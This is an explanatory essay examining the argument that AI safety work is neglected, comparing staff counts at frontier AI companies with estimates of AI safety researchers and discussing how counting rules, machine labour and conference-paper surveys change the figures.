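# How many people work on AGI compared with other large projects, and what this says about the neglectedness argument

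## Why do people count the workers on a problem?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Several companies have said they intend to build it. Other people, some of them at the same companies, work on keeping such systems from doing serious harm. Those who want more people to join this work often point out how few do it. They compare their numbers with those of the Manhattan Project (the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War), people who work on climate change, or the astronomers and engineers who look for asteroids that might hit the Earth.

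People choosing a career or deciding where to give money want to know where one more person or dollar would do the most good. They want to know the marginal value of the work, which is the good that one more unit of effort does, given the effort others already make. Nobody can observe marginal value directly, but people can roughly count the workers on a problem, so they use the headcount as evidence of it.

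### The headcount argument

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The problem is important: a great deal depends on whether people solve it.
2. Few people work on it.
3. The people who start early on a problem achieve more, each, than those who join once many others are at work.
4. So one more person who joins now would achieve a lot.

Anyone can check the claims about a problem's importance and the number of people working on it against the facts of that problem. The claim about early effort is meant to hold for problems in general. Without it, we couldn't infer from a small headcount what the next person can do.

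80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, uses fruit-picking in *Want to do good?* to explain that general claim. Pickers start with the fruit they can reach from the ground, and once they have eaten it, every further meal takes longer to gather. Economists call this diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of mass immunisation of children. It is an extremely effective way to improve health, but governments and several large foundations already work hard on it, so a new donor is less likely to find a top opportunity there. The same page gives a separate reason to work on neglected problems. When nobody has tried to solve a problem, nobody knows how hard it is, so the first people to try also find out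 whether others should follow.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver*, if two problems are roughly similar in importance, the 100th person on one is likely to make a much larger difference than the 10,000th person on the other. People easily leave out the condition about importance in conversation.

Qureshi (2026) gives a recent and complete version of the argument in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. Qureshi argues that advanced AI could bring risks as severe as human extinction, and cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on them, but suggests that "a few thousand" is closer to the truth. The article compares this with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 of the World Health Organization. Qureshi concludes that "each additional person working to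 address them can make a bigger difference".

The comparison is a little odd. A few thousand people is about the size of the Nature Conservancy's staff, so there is no gap between those two numbers. The gap depends on the many other organisations in the Conservancy's field, which the article mentions but does not count. The article also compares people who focus on a particular set of risks with entire payrolls, which presumably include support staff such as accountants.

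In 80,000 Hours' career guide, the chapter *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* draws a bigger contrast, between about 1,000 people and the "millions of people working on climate change or global health". It tells readers that by switching careers they could be among the first 10,000 to help.

Stephen McAleese, who produced the 2025 count, also made one in 2022. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he wrote that the number matters because the marginal value of work in an area is proportional to how neglected the area is. This is a stronger claim than any in the 80,000 Hours article, where the phrase is "a bigger difference", with no amount given. If neglectedness means having few workers, proportionality implies that the next person to join a field with half as many people can do twice as much good, all else being equal.

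People also use headcounts to answer the opposite worry, that a field is full. McAleese reports that in 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, responded to the idea that AI safety had no room left by estimating that the field had about ten groups of about ten researchers each.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A headcount bears on only one of the considerations that people weigh when they compare problems. The scheme they use came from Coefficient Giving, a large foundation that used to be Open Philanthropy, and 80,000 Hours developed it further. In words, it consists of three questions:

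- **Importance**, or scale: how much good would come of solving the whole problem?
- **Tractability**, or solvability: if people put in a given percentage more effort, say twice as much, what share of the problem would they solve?
- **Neglectedness**: how little effort does the problem receive already?

A problem can do very well on one question and still be a poor choice. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as an example. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from it in some way, and only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its physical causes, but one reason there are so few is that many scientists think the problem is very hard. Even the people who use the headcount argument most do not choose problems by neglectedness alone. In a note to its article on AI, 80,000 Hours grants that factory farming seems even more neglected than AI risk in absolute terms, but it ranks AI higher,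 largely because of the possible scale of the harm.

80,000 Hours tells readers to look for problems that are "large in scale, tractable, and unduly neglected by the rest of society". The word "unduly" matters because others may have stayed away from a problem for good reasons.

### What counts as working on AGI

Definitions of AGI differ, and METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, collects several in its short briefing *AGI*. The usual definition is a system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. A 1997 definition described systems usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI in 2023 and already placed ChatGPT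 at the lowest, "Emerging AGI". Other definitions are based on an economic result, such as $100 billion in profits, rather than on abilities.

These differences change who counts as working on AGI. If chatbots are already an early kind of AGI, everybody who improves them counts. If AGI means a system that can carry out months-long projects at an expert's level, as it does in the rest of METR's briefing, a strict count might include only people at companies that are trying to build one.

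The word "working" creates a worse ambiguity. It can mean capability work, which makes AI systems more capable and includes work aimed at AGI, or safety work, which is meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Safety work may be technical, such as research on alignment (getting a system to act as its makers intend) or control (safeguards in case it does not), or non-technical, such as policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese defines safety work more narrowly than many people would. He counts only work to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, and leaves out matters such as bias and the safety of self-driving cars.

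"People working on AGI" can mean people doing capability work, people doing safety work, or both. The headcount argument hardly applies to capability work, because an activity that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year is not short of effort. Many who make the argument would also be sorry to see that work go faster. For safety work, the argument at least has a starting point, because few people do it. Adding the two groups together gives a total that is no use for judging whether either kind of work is neglected.

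One reasonable comparison between the two groups is of safety work with capability work, but the result depends heavily on the unit. The 80,000 Hours career guide compares people with money when it contrasts about 1,000 people working on alignment and control with the hundreds of billions of dollars spent each year on more powerful AI. The guide also estimates that there are probably under 10,000 researchers at the frontier of AI, so the ratio in people is less than ten to one. It gives a rough and deliberately high figure of $1 billion a year for alignment and control, which makes the ratio in money hundreds to one. Much of the spending on capability work goes to computer chips, which a count of people leaves out. When the measures disagree, 80,000 Hours advises using the one that shows more resources, so a problem with 1,000 full-time staff and $10 billion a year should count as a $10 billion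 problem.

### How one project can have several sizes

Even after people agree on the kind of work, they have to set a counting boundary, a rule for whom to include. It might include only researchers, all of a company's staff, or suppliers and construction workers too. Todd put the number of capability researchers in 2022 at more than 100,000. McAleese thought the true number was far lower, because he used a narrower definition that included only researchers who push the state of the art forward.

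The definition of who counts can also change within a single argument. The career guide describes its figure of about 1,000 as people doing research on alignment and control, but the 2025 count behind it also includes non-technical workers, who make up nearly half of the total.

80,000 Hours warns of two more difficulties. The first is that defining a problem narrowly can make it look more pressing. "Combating malaria" will rank above "global health", for example, because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. Anyone who measures the importance of a broad problem but counts only the workers on a narrow part of it will therefore exaggerate the case for joining. The second difficulty is indirect effort. Few people set out to prevent ageing, yet much ordinary biomedical research helps to prevent it. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and adjusts for indirect effort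 when it assesses tractability, because doubling direct effort will achieve less if most of the useful work happens elsewhere. An engineer who makes a commercial AI system follow instructions more reliably may likewise contribute something to AI safety without appearing on any list of safety workers.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *There can be highly neglected solutions to less neglected problems* proposes yet another count, of the people who work on a particular solution. By that count, a newcomer to a crowded problem might still find a promising approach that almost no one else is working on.

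Counts also depend on the period they cover. Peak employment is the largest number of people working on a project at one time, and cumulative employment is the total number of people the project ever hired. A third measure, the full-time equivalent (FTE), counts work rather than people. One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, or part-time work that adds up to the same amount. McAleese uses FTEs because he wants to measure the field's capacity for research, so he counts two people who each work 20 hours a week as one.

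An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A university builds a telescope over three years. Twenty scientists work on it throughout, full time for two years and half time in the third. In the second year the university also fills 80 posts with builders, but the site is cold and every builder leaves after six months, so 160 different people pass through those posts. The number of people who built the telescope is then

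- 20, for somebody who counts only the scientists;
- 100, for somebody who counts all staff at the peak (20 scientists and 80 builders);
- 180, for somebody who counts everyone the university ever hired (20 scientists and 160 builders).

All of these counts are correct. The count rises from 20 to 100 when it includes workers other than scientists, and from 100 to 180 when it includes everyone ever hired instead of only those employed at the peak. In FTE, the whole project took 130 person-years of work: 20 in the first year, 100 in the second and 10 in the third. If another university built an identical telescope in the same way, a careless writer could compare the scientists at one university with everyone ever hired at the other and report that one project was nine times the size of the other.

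Comparisons between AGI work and other large projects carry this danger. Counts of AI safety workers usually include only people working in the field at about the time of the count. A figure for a past wartime programme may cover the people employed in its busiest month or everyone who ever worked on it, and may or may not include construction workers.

The headcount argument therefore requires two things. First, the numbers must be right, and both sides of each comparison must be counted by the same rule. Second, a small number must support the conclusion that one more person would achieve a lot.

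## How many people are building AGI?

There is no census of the people who build AGI, only two surveys of projects, some staff numbers for the leading companies and a few guesses about larger groups. The most reliable number is for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It reported about 5,300 employees as of 30 September 2026 in a legal filing for its plan to sell shares to the public. Most of the other numbers come from unnamed insiders, market research firms that rarely explain their methods, or rough calculations.

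### Projects that set out to build AGI

The narrowest count includes only projects that set out to build AGI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has tried twice to list them all. Its 2017 survey found 45 projects in 30 countries. Its *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects in 37 countries.

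Nearly all of this apparent growth comes from better searching. For both surveys, the institute read the field's journal and conference proceedings and searched the web. In 2020 it also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. It found many projects that had already existed in 2017, and adding them raised its total for that year to 70. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020, so 13 projects stopped and 15 started over the three years.

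The survey defined AGI broadly, as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains but need not be as able as a person. It also counted computer emulations of brains as a kind of AGI, so two of the four largest projects on the list were Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, both academic projects in Lausanne. The other two were DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and OpenAI. The survey required some sign of work, and it separately listed a great many projects that claimed a focus on AGI but showed no other activity.

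The number of projects is a poor guide to the number of people working on them. Most of the 72 projects were small or medium-sized, and the largest had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. If a project with 300 people closed and three projects with three people each opened, there would be two more projects but 291 fewer people working on them.

Fitzgerald and colleagues call their count of 72 projects a lower bound. They searched mainly in English, collected most of their data between June and September 2020, and used only published information, so they would have missed any secret project. They found no large government project and only nine projects with identifiable military connections, mostly for basic research.

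The survey's conclusion that the field had changed little since 2017 was soon out of date. The survey does not include Anthropic, which raised its first funding in May 2021 and now employs thousands of people. The staff numbers of a few companies are now a better guide to how many people are building AGI than another list of projects would be.

### All staff at the leading companies

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The article cites the registration statement Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 so that it could offer shares to the American public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives the same numbers.

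Anthropic described itself as a team of around 40 when it raised money in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that it grew from 85 to 300 people within one year, which must have been 2023 given the other figures.

| Date | Anthropic employees | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | about 40 | Company announcement, in Financial Express |
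| Start of 2023 | 85 | Reporting by Pasricha |
| Later in 2023 | 300 | Reporting by Pasricha |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | Filing, in IBTimes UK |
| 30 September 2025 | about 2,000 | Calculated from the 170% growth over the following year in IBTimes UK |
| 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | Filing, in IBTimes UK |

The staff grew 5.6-fold in the 21 months from the end of 2024 to September 2026. This is about 2.7-fold per year, or a doubling every eight or nine months. In the two years before that, the staff grew faster, at about 3.3-fold per year, but from a much smaller base.

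This trend can't be extrapolated very far. At 2.7 times per year, Anthropic would have about 5.5 million employees in September 2033, close to the 6.4 million or so in the whole American technology industry today. But at the current rate, any staff number for Anthropic goes out of date within months. Comparing its staff at the end of 2024 with a 2026 figure for another field would understate Anthropic's size by a factor of more than five.

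OpenAI has also filed for a share offering, but the filing is confidential, so it gives the public no headcount (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). The available figures differ widely. Data mostly from market research firms indicated about 7,400 employees in autumn 2025. Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, gives about 4,500 for March 2026, with a plan to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. The Financial Times got those figures from two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

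It is much more likely that the higher number was wrong than that OpenAI lost 2,900 people in about six months and then decided to hire 3,500. Firms such as RocketReach, PitchBook and LeadIQ sell staff estimates for many companies. They don't always explain their methods, which can include collecting LinkedIn profiles, surveying companies and reading the news. Their estimates are often higher than press figures. The reason isn't known, but some of the LinkedIn profiles may belong to contractors or to former employees who haven't updated theirs. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had cautioned against the higher numbers for his company. A trend line through the press figures alone would not have put OpenAI at 7,400 people until 2027.

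Some estimates are also dated only by year, so whoever uses them has to pick a day. For a company that doubles its staff every year, a date that is six months off changes the number by about 40%.

Anthropic's filing provides a check on the market research numbers for that company. In autumn 2025, market research data put Anthropic at about 2,300 employees. The filing implies about 2,000 for that September, so the estimate was perhaps 15% too high. The estimate for OpenAI was more than 60% above a press figure from half a year later, by which time the company had presumably grown. Such estimates can therefore be roughly right for one company and badly wrong for its closest competitor, and an outsider can't tell in advance which ones will be accurate.

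According to press figures, OpenAI has grown a little more slowly than Anthropic. Its staff grew from 770 in November 2023 to 4,500 in March 2026, a factor of about 2.1 per year. Its plan to reach 8,000 by December would continue growth at about the same pace, but comparisons should not treat that planned total as its current headcount.

Some of this growth also comes from existing workers changing employers. Tetley mentions that in March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, an AI security start-up, and announced plans to buy Astral, which makes tools for programmers. An acquisition raises the buyer's headcount without adding new workers. Similarly, a researcher who moves from Google to Anthropic adds to Anthropic's headcount but not to the number of people in the field. The growth of one company therefore overstates the growth of the field.

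Data from autumn 2025 put DeepMind at about 6,700 employees, growing by a factor of 1.4 per year. This is the weakest of the three estimates because half of the data points came from one source.

Google's staff count is the hardest to compare with those of other AI companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, explains the difficulty in the notes to its database of staff numbers. For a company like Google, which does many things besides AI, it counts the staff of the main AI division. An accountant at OpenAI is therefore included in the total, but one who does similar work at Google may not be. The count may also leave out Google employees in other divisions who work on AI research or products.

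The database has other limits. Epoch AI tries to count only full-time, permanent staff and exclude groups such as part-time data contractors, but not all of the reports it draws on do the same. Companies also outsource different amounts of work, so two companies could use the same amount of labour and report very different headcounts. Epoch AI rates each data point as "Confident" or "Likely" and warns that none is completely reliable. Alibaba, a large Chinese developer, was missing from the database because too little information was available.

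Anthropic's 5,300 employees, OpenAI's 4,500 and DeepMind's 6,700 give a rough total of 16,500, which would rise to 20,000 if OpenAI carries out its hiring plan. The figures are from different dates, and DeepMind's is a year old. The total also leaves out xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), Meta's AI division and the Chinese company DeepSeek, each of which seemed to be smaller than Anthropic in 2025. The companies closest to AGI probably employed about 20,000 people in late 2026, and perhaps many more. In 2025 Epoch AI put the staff of the frontier laboratories at "on the order of 10,000". That is an order-of-magnitude estimate, so the two totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

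### How many of them do research?

Company totals include people who sell subscriptions, answer customers, handle contracts and run the offices. They also include safety staff, who should be counted separately. Readers probably take "people building AGI" to mean the smaller group who design, train and test the models.

That group is much harder to count. The news reports on Anthropic's filing give one number for the whole company. The report on OpenAI's plans is slightly more helpful. It says that new staff will work largely in product development, engineering, research and sales, but not how many will go to each. Epoch AI notes only that there must be fewer researchers than employees. The 80,000 Hours estimate of under 10,000 researchers at the frontier is consistent with that, but it gives only an upper bound.

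The number of researchers depends on what share of the roughly 20,000 staff do research. A fifth would mean 4,000 researchers, and half would mean 10,000. Both shares are invented for illustration, but the published headcounts are consistent with either.

Research staff also may not have grown as fast as the companies. When Anthropic had 40 people, it was raising money for the infrastructure to study increasingly powerful models, and it had no product. It released Claude in March 2023 and has since become a large business. According to IBTimes UK, its revenue rose by about 1,200% in the year to September 2026. Growth like that requires hiring people to deal with customers, so Anthropic's research staff may well have grown by less than the factor of 2.7 for the company as a whole.

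The line between research and other work is also blurred. Training a large model takes engineers who keep thousands of chips running together, and a company can choose whether to call them researchers. An engineer who builds a coding product may collect examples of the model's mistakes, which are then used to train the next model. Whether someone's work brings AGI sooner depends less on their job title than on what they do each day, which outsiders can't see.

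### Researchers elsewhere, and the people who supply them

The next definition includes everyone who does research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. The best-known figure is still Todd's guess of more than 100,000 in 2022. Todd and McAleese disagree about whom to include, so a better count would not settle their dispute.

Each count has some merit. Fitzgerald and colleagues observed in 2020 that most AI research dealt with narrow AI, meaning systems limited to one field or set of tasks. Someone who trains a program to find tumours in scans does machine-learning research but is not trying to build AGI. Still, the method may turn out to work on other things, and companies that are trying to build AGI can read the paper. The wide count therefore includes people who may contribute to AGI by accident, but using it as the number of people working on AGI would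 be as odd as counting every chemist as working on new antibiotics.

The widest boundary adds the people who make the chips and build and run the data centres. Counting them would require dividing their time between AGI and other work. A chip factory may supply phone and car makers as well as AI companies, and the same data centre can be used to train a new model at night and to serve customers by day. No fact settles how much of an electrician's year went into AGI, so any figure for this group would depend mostly on the rule chosen for dividing people's time.

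Counting only Anthropic's employees leaves out most of what the company pays for. In the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, nearly three times the $3.152 billion it spent on personnel. The computing and infrastructure money went to machines and to the companies that make, house and power them. It can't be converted directly into a number of workers, because part of it pays for electricity and part is the suppliers' profit.

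### AI systems as labour

All of these counts include only people. AI systems now do part of the work of building AI systems, and nobody has yet found a good way to include that work in a headcount.

In 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, Epoch AI tried to estimate how many human workers would match the output of the systems OpenAI could run, on tasks those systems could already do. It called these "digital workers". Epoch AI divided the number of tokens the models produce in a day by the number a person gets through in a working day. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and are somewhat shorter than a word on average.

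Epoch AI estimated the first number in two ways:

- **From the chips.** OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s (a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia), and used about 44% of them to run models rather than to train them or do experiments. Those chips could do about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token, which gives something like 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
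- **From the users.** ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion. Other companies' software, which connects to the models directly, might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion.

Combining the two gave a middle value of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models processed about 35 trillion a day in July 2025, so the figure is at least plausible.

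The human side is more doubtful. Epoch AI used an estimate that people think at about 380 words per minute, which comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, over an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers. But this assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

Epoch AI therefore tried a second conversion, based on software tasks that METR had timed people doing. For a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would be equivalent to 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

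Putting the two conversions together, Epoch AI arrived at 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that range is 750 times the bottom. An older method gives a lower answer still. It divides the computing power of the chips by a guess at the computing power of the human brain, and for OpenAI it yields about 100,000 workers, which lies below the whole interval. (Epoch AI describes that result as around 500 times smaller than its own, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70.)

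Even if the 7 million figure were exact, it would not be the number of people building AGI. It applies only to tasks that the systems can do, and Epoch AI says that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees. If a model can do eight of a job's ten tasks, a person must still do the other two, however many copies of the model are running. Most of the tokens also went to customers who wanted help with emails and homework, not to research for OpenAI.

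OpenAI could, though, move some of its chips from serving customers to its own research. Epoch AI says companies might concentrate their digital workers on AI research, and notes that these 7 million workers would far outnumber the roughly 10,000 people the frontier labs then employed. How much this would speed up research depends on whether the systems can do the tasks that are bottlenecks.

Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports newer figures from an amended version of Anthropic's filing. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The volume of code per engineer in the three months to September was more than 45 times the 2024 average. In April 2026, the value of the company's own use of Claude, at customer prices, exceeded its monthly personnel expenses for the first time.

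The last of these compares Claude's usage with staff pay excluding shares, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's AI labour had become larger than its human labour. Share-based pay rose by $1.9 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, so it must have made up at least 60% of the $3.152 billion in personnel expenses. The pay that Claude's usage exceeded was therefore the smaller part of staff costs. The usage is also valued at the price customers pay, which is not what it costs Anthropic to run the model, and neither amount measures how much useful work Claude did.

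The figure for code has a similar weakness. More code is not the same as more progress, and a model that writes quickly may write more than anyone needs. Anthropic also had a reason to choose impressive numbers, since the filing is meant to interest investors. Still, the change is very large. According to the filing, engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing the work of AI systems and less time writing code line by line.

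Headcount has become a worse measure of the effort that goes into building AGI, because employees can direct a growing amount of machine labour. Anthropic's staff grew 5.6-fold from the end of 2024 to September 2026, and the work they could do almost certainly grew by more, though nobody can say how much more. Adding digital workers to the number of employees would not help, because the number of digital workers is far more uncertain. It is better to report the number of people and note the growth in machine labour separately.

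Some of that labour goes into safety. According to the filing, Claude helps to automate safety audits, run experiments and write code. Counts of people therefore understate the effort on both capability work and safety work, and not necessarily by the same proportion. For someone choosing a career, it hardly matters how few people are doing a task if a model can do it well. How much one more person can add depends on how many others are doing the work that models still can't do, and company headcounts don't count those people separately.

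## How many people work on making AGI safe?

An AI company's staff total includes its safety workers but doesn't show how many there are. Many other safety workers are at charities, universities and government institutes. The most detailed attempts to count them all come from McAleese, who estimated in 2022 that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), 300 in technical work and 100 in non-technical work. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated 1,100 FTEs, 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

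Estimates for earlier years were much lower. Todd thought that about 30 people did technical safety research in 2017. An article in Vox put the number working on it full time at about 50 in 2020, and a presentation put it below 100 in 2021. Other estimates for 2022 ranged from 100 to 300. The highest was based on a database called AI Watch and had a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500.

### Counting organisation by organisation

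In 2022 McAleese listed the organisations he knew of that did AI safety work and estimated how many full-time researchers each one had. His best sources were each organisation's staff page and people who worked there. He also counted publication authors and looked at LinkedIn. He put 80 technical researchers, such as independent researchers and students, in a row called "Other". He found them among the authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research.

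His estimates add up to 277 technical and 86 non-technical FTEs, or 363 in all, which he rounded to 400. His lower and upper bounds for each organisation add up to 140 and 761. This range is too wide for the organisations he listed, because their true total could only reach either end if he had been badly wrong in the same direction about every one. It also makes no allowance for organisations he didn't know about, which would add to the total.

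For 2025 he used the same method with a longer list. He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output, and then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" for each. The technical list has 70 organisations with 629 FTEs. Three closed in 2024, which leaves 67 with 604 FTEs.

The totals in the post don't quite match. The last line of the technical table gives 645 FTEs, but the rows add up to 629, so the higher number probably comes from an earlier version. The text gives 500 non-technical FTEs at 49 organisations, while the table gives 489 at 45. These differences don't change the overall figure of about 1,100.

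McAleese put each organisation in one category. Adding up the rows by category gives these totals:

| Type of work | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Technical** | **604** |
| General or mixed research | 190 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
| Safety of systems that learn by trial and error | 29 |
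| AI security | 21 |
| Control | 11 |
| Systems of several AI agents | 11 |
| Other technical | 38 |
| **Non-technical** | **489** |
| Governance | 223 |
| Research | 161 |
| Advocacy | 79 |
| Other non-technical | 26 |

The smaller categories are very rough. For example, all 40 people listed for Anthropic fall under interpretability, although the company also does other kinds of safety research. Ten of the 11 people listed under control work at Redwood Research.

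### How fast the field has grown

McAleese estimated growth from the same lists. For each year from 2010 to 2025, he added up the staff of every listed organisation that existed that year, and fitted a curve. In technical work, the number of organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of FTEs by 21%. In non-technical work, both grew by about 30% a year, although a straight line also fits those data well.

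McAleese didn't have past staff numbers, so he assumed that each organisation had been the same size since its founding. His model therefore gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. The model gave about 50 people for 2015. A reader who remembered the field then thought at most 30 had worked on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. The assumption also makes the technical total jump from 56 to 108 in one year, because five groups on the list date from 2016 and enter at full size.

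Inflating the early years makes growth look slower than it was. Comparing the two counts directly avoids this problem and gives growth of 30% a year, from 277 technical FTEs in 2022 to 604 in 2025. But this comparison overstates growth, because the 2025 list is more complete. It has 11 technical entries, with 75 FTEs between them, that date from before 2022 and don't appear by name in the 2022 count. If all 75 were already at work in 2022, the true total that year was 352 and growth since then has been about 20% a year. The real rate was probably between 20% and 30%.

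One reader compared the 21% with growth of 30–40% a year in capability research and concluded that safety was growing more slowly. That may well be true, but the gap could be much smaller than the difference between those two numbers.

The more complete list also makes it harder to judge McAleese's 2022 forecast. In his model, the number of technical researchers grew by 28% a year and reached 484 in 2025. He found 604, so the forecast was about 20% too low. Without the 75 FTEs at organisations he had previously overlooked, he would have found 529, and the forecast would have been 9% too low. More than half of the error therefore seems to come from better searching rather than faster growth.

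### Who is missing, and who shouldn't be there

Several readers thought the numbers for the big AI companies were too low. McAleese lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees at the time, so 40 would be 2%. One reader believed that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had worked from the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted only teams working full time on safety or interpretability. He said he could have underestimated organisations that were growing so fast, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

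Even a large mistake here would not change the total much. The three companies make up a seventh of the technical count, so tripling their numbers would add 170 people. Another reader found that the table overcounted Apart Research, a small research organisation, by listing it twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. McAleese said this was a mistake, and the table now has one entry of 30.

A bigger problem is that the count misses people who work on safety outside the organisations known for it. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, pointed out that it really measures how many people work at AI safety organisations, which leaves out a lot of university work and a number of Chinese groups. The researcher's group had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 in the table. McAleese accepted the general point. Someone who spends half the week on ordinary language-model research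 and half on alignment does not appear in his count at all. In a 2024 forum discussion of the old figure of 400 people, he had already said he suspected academic safety work was growing faster than the new organisations.

The non-technical count has the opposite problem, because some of the organisations in it do many other things. The 2025 table gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre. An employee there guessed that perhaps a quarter of them do work relevant to governing advanced AI. Readers had made similar complaints in 2022, and one said that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, had well under ten people focused on safety. McAleese kept his estimate of 10 for the think tank that year and raised it to 20 in 2025.

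He also added organisations that he could have counted in 2022 but didn't, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. Of the 489 non-technical FTEs, 107 are at organisations that were founded before 2022 but are missing from that year's table. So a good part of the rise from 100 to 500 comes from counting more of the existing organisations rather than from new people.

One reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. McAleese's old estimate for 2016 was fewer than 50 technical researchers, and his new one was more than 100. If each new count adds people who had already been working for years, the latest one presumably misses people too, and the reader suggested that the true number might be 50–100% higher. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations, but also that he had used different assumptions in his two models. In 2022 he had assumed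 that each organisation grew steadily from its founding, which gives lower numbers for past years than assuming constant staff. The 2016 revision is therefore weak evidence of an undercount.

A fairer test is to compare the two lists, assuming that the organisations McAleese missed in 2022 were already as large as they were in 2025. On that assumption, he missed 75 technical and 107 non-technical FTEs, or 50% of the 363 he counted. If the 2025 list missed the same proportion, the true number would be about 1,650. If it missed as many FTEs as it counted, the true number would be 2,200. The lists don't particularly support that higher number, but they can't rule it out, because comparing them can't show how many people are missing from both.

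### Where "a few thousand" comes from

The 80,000 Hours career guide gives a figure of around 1,000 people working on alignment and control, which seems inconsistent with the "a few thousand" in the organization's article on AI.

80,000 Hours bases the lower figure on McAleese's 2025 total for technical and non-technical work combined, so the figure isn't independent evidence. The technical part alone would be 600 people.

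80,000 Hours gives a reason for the higher figure but no calculation. It thinks 1,100 may be an undercount because that figure includes only organisations that explicitly call themselves AI safety organisations. The higher figure also covers more kinds of risk, including the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power as well as the danger that people lose control of AI systems. But the career guide says that only tens of people work directly on concentration of power, so the extra risks can't account for many of the extra people. Most of the difference must come from people at universities, companies and public bodies who work on the same risks under another name.

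The figures of 600, 1,100 and "a few thousand" can all describe the same field. The first counts technical staff at safety organisations, the second counts all staff at those organisations, and the third counts everybody who focuses on the main risks, wherever they work.

### A check from conference papers

Searching published papers can find safety researchers without relying on anybody's list of organisations. Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at a few large annual conferences. One count covers every paper accepted at three of them (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counts the papers at ten conferences, including those three, from 2020 to 2025, as part of an argument that safety research ignores harm to Black people.

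| Year | Accepted papers, three conferences | Safety papers | Share | Safety papers, ten conferences (Silva) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | | |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | | |

The row for 2026 has no papers from NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

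In both counts, a language model from the DeepSeek family used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes, such as safety, ethics or general machine learning. Silva defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put the robustness of narrower systems in a different class. A second pass removed papers in which safety was only a side issue, which cut the number of safety papers over the six years from 3,172 to 2,182.

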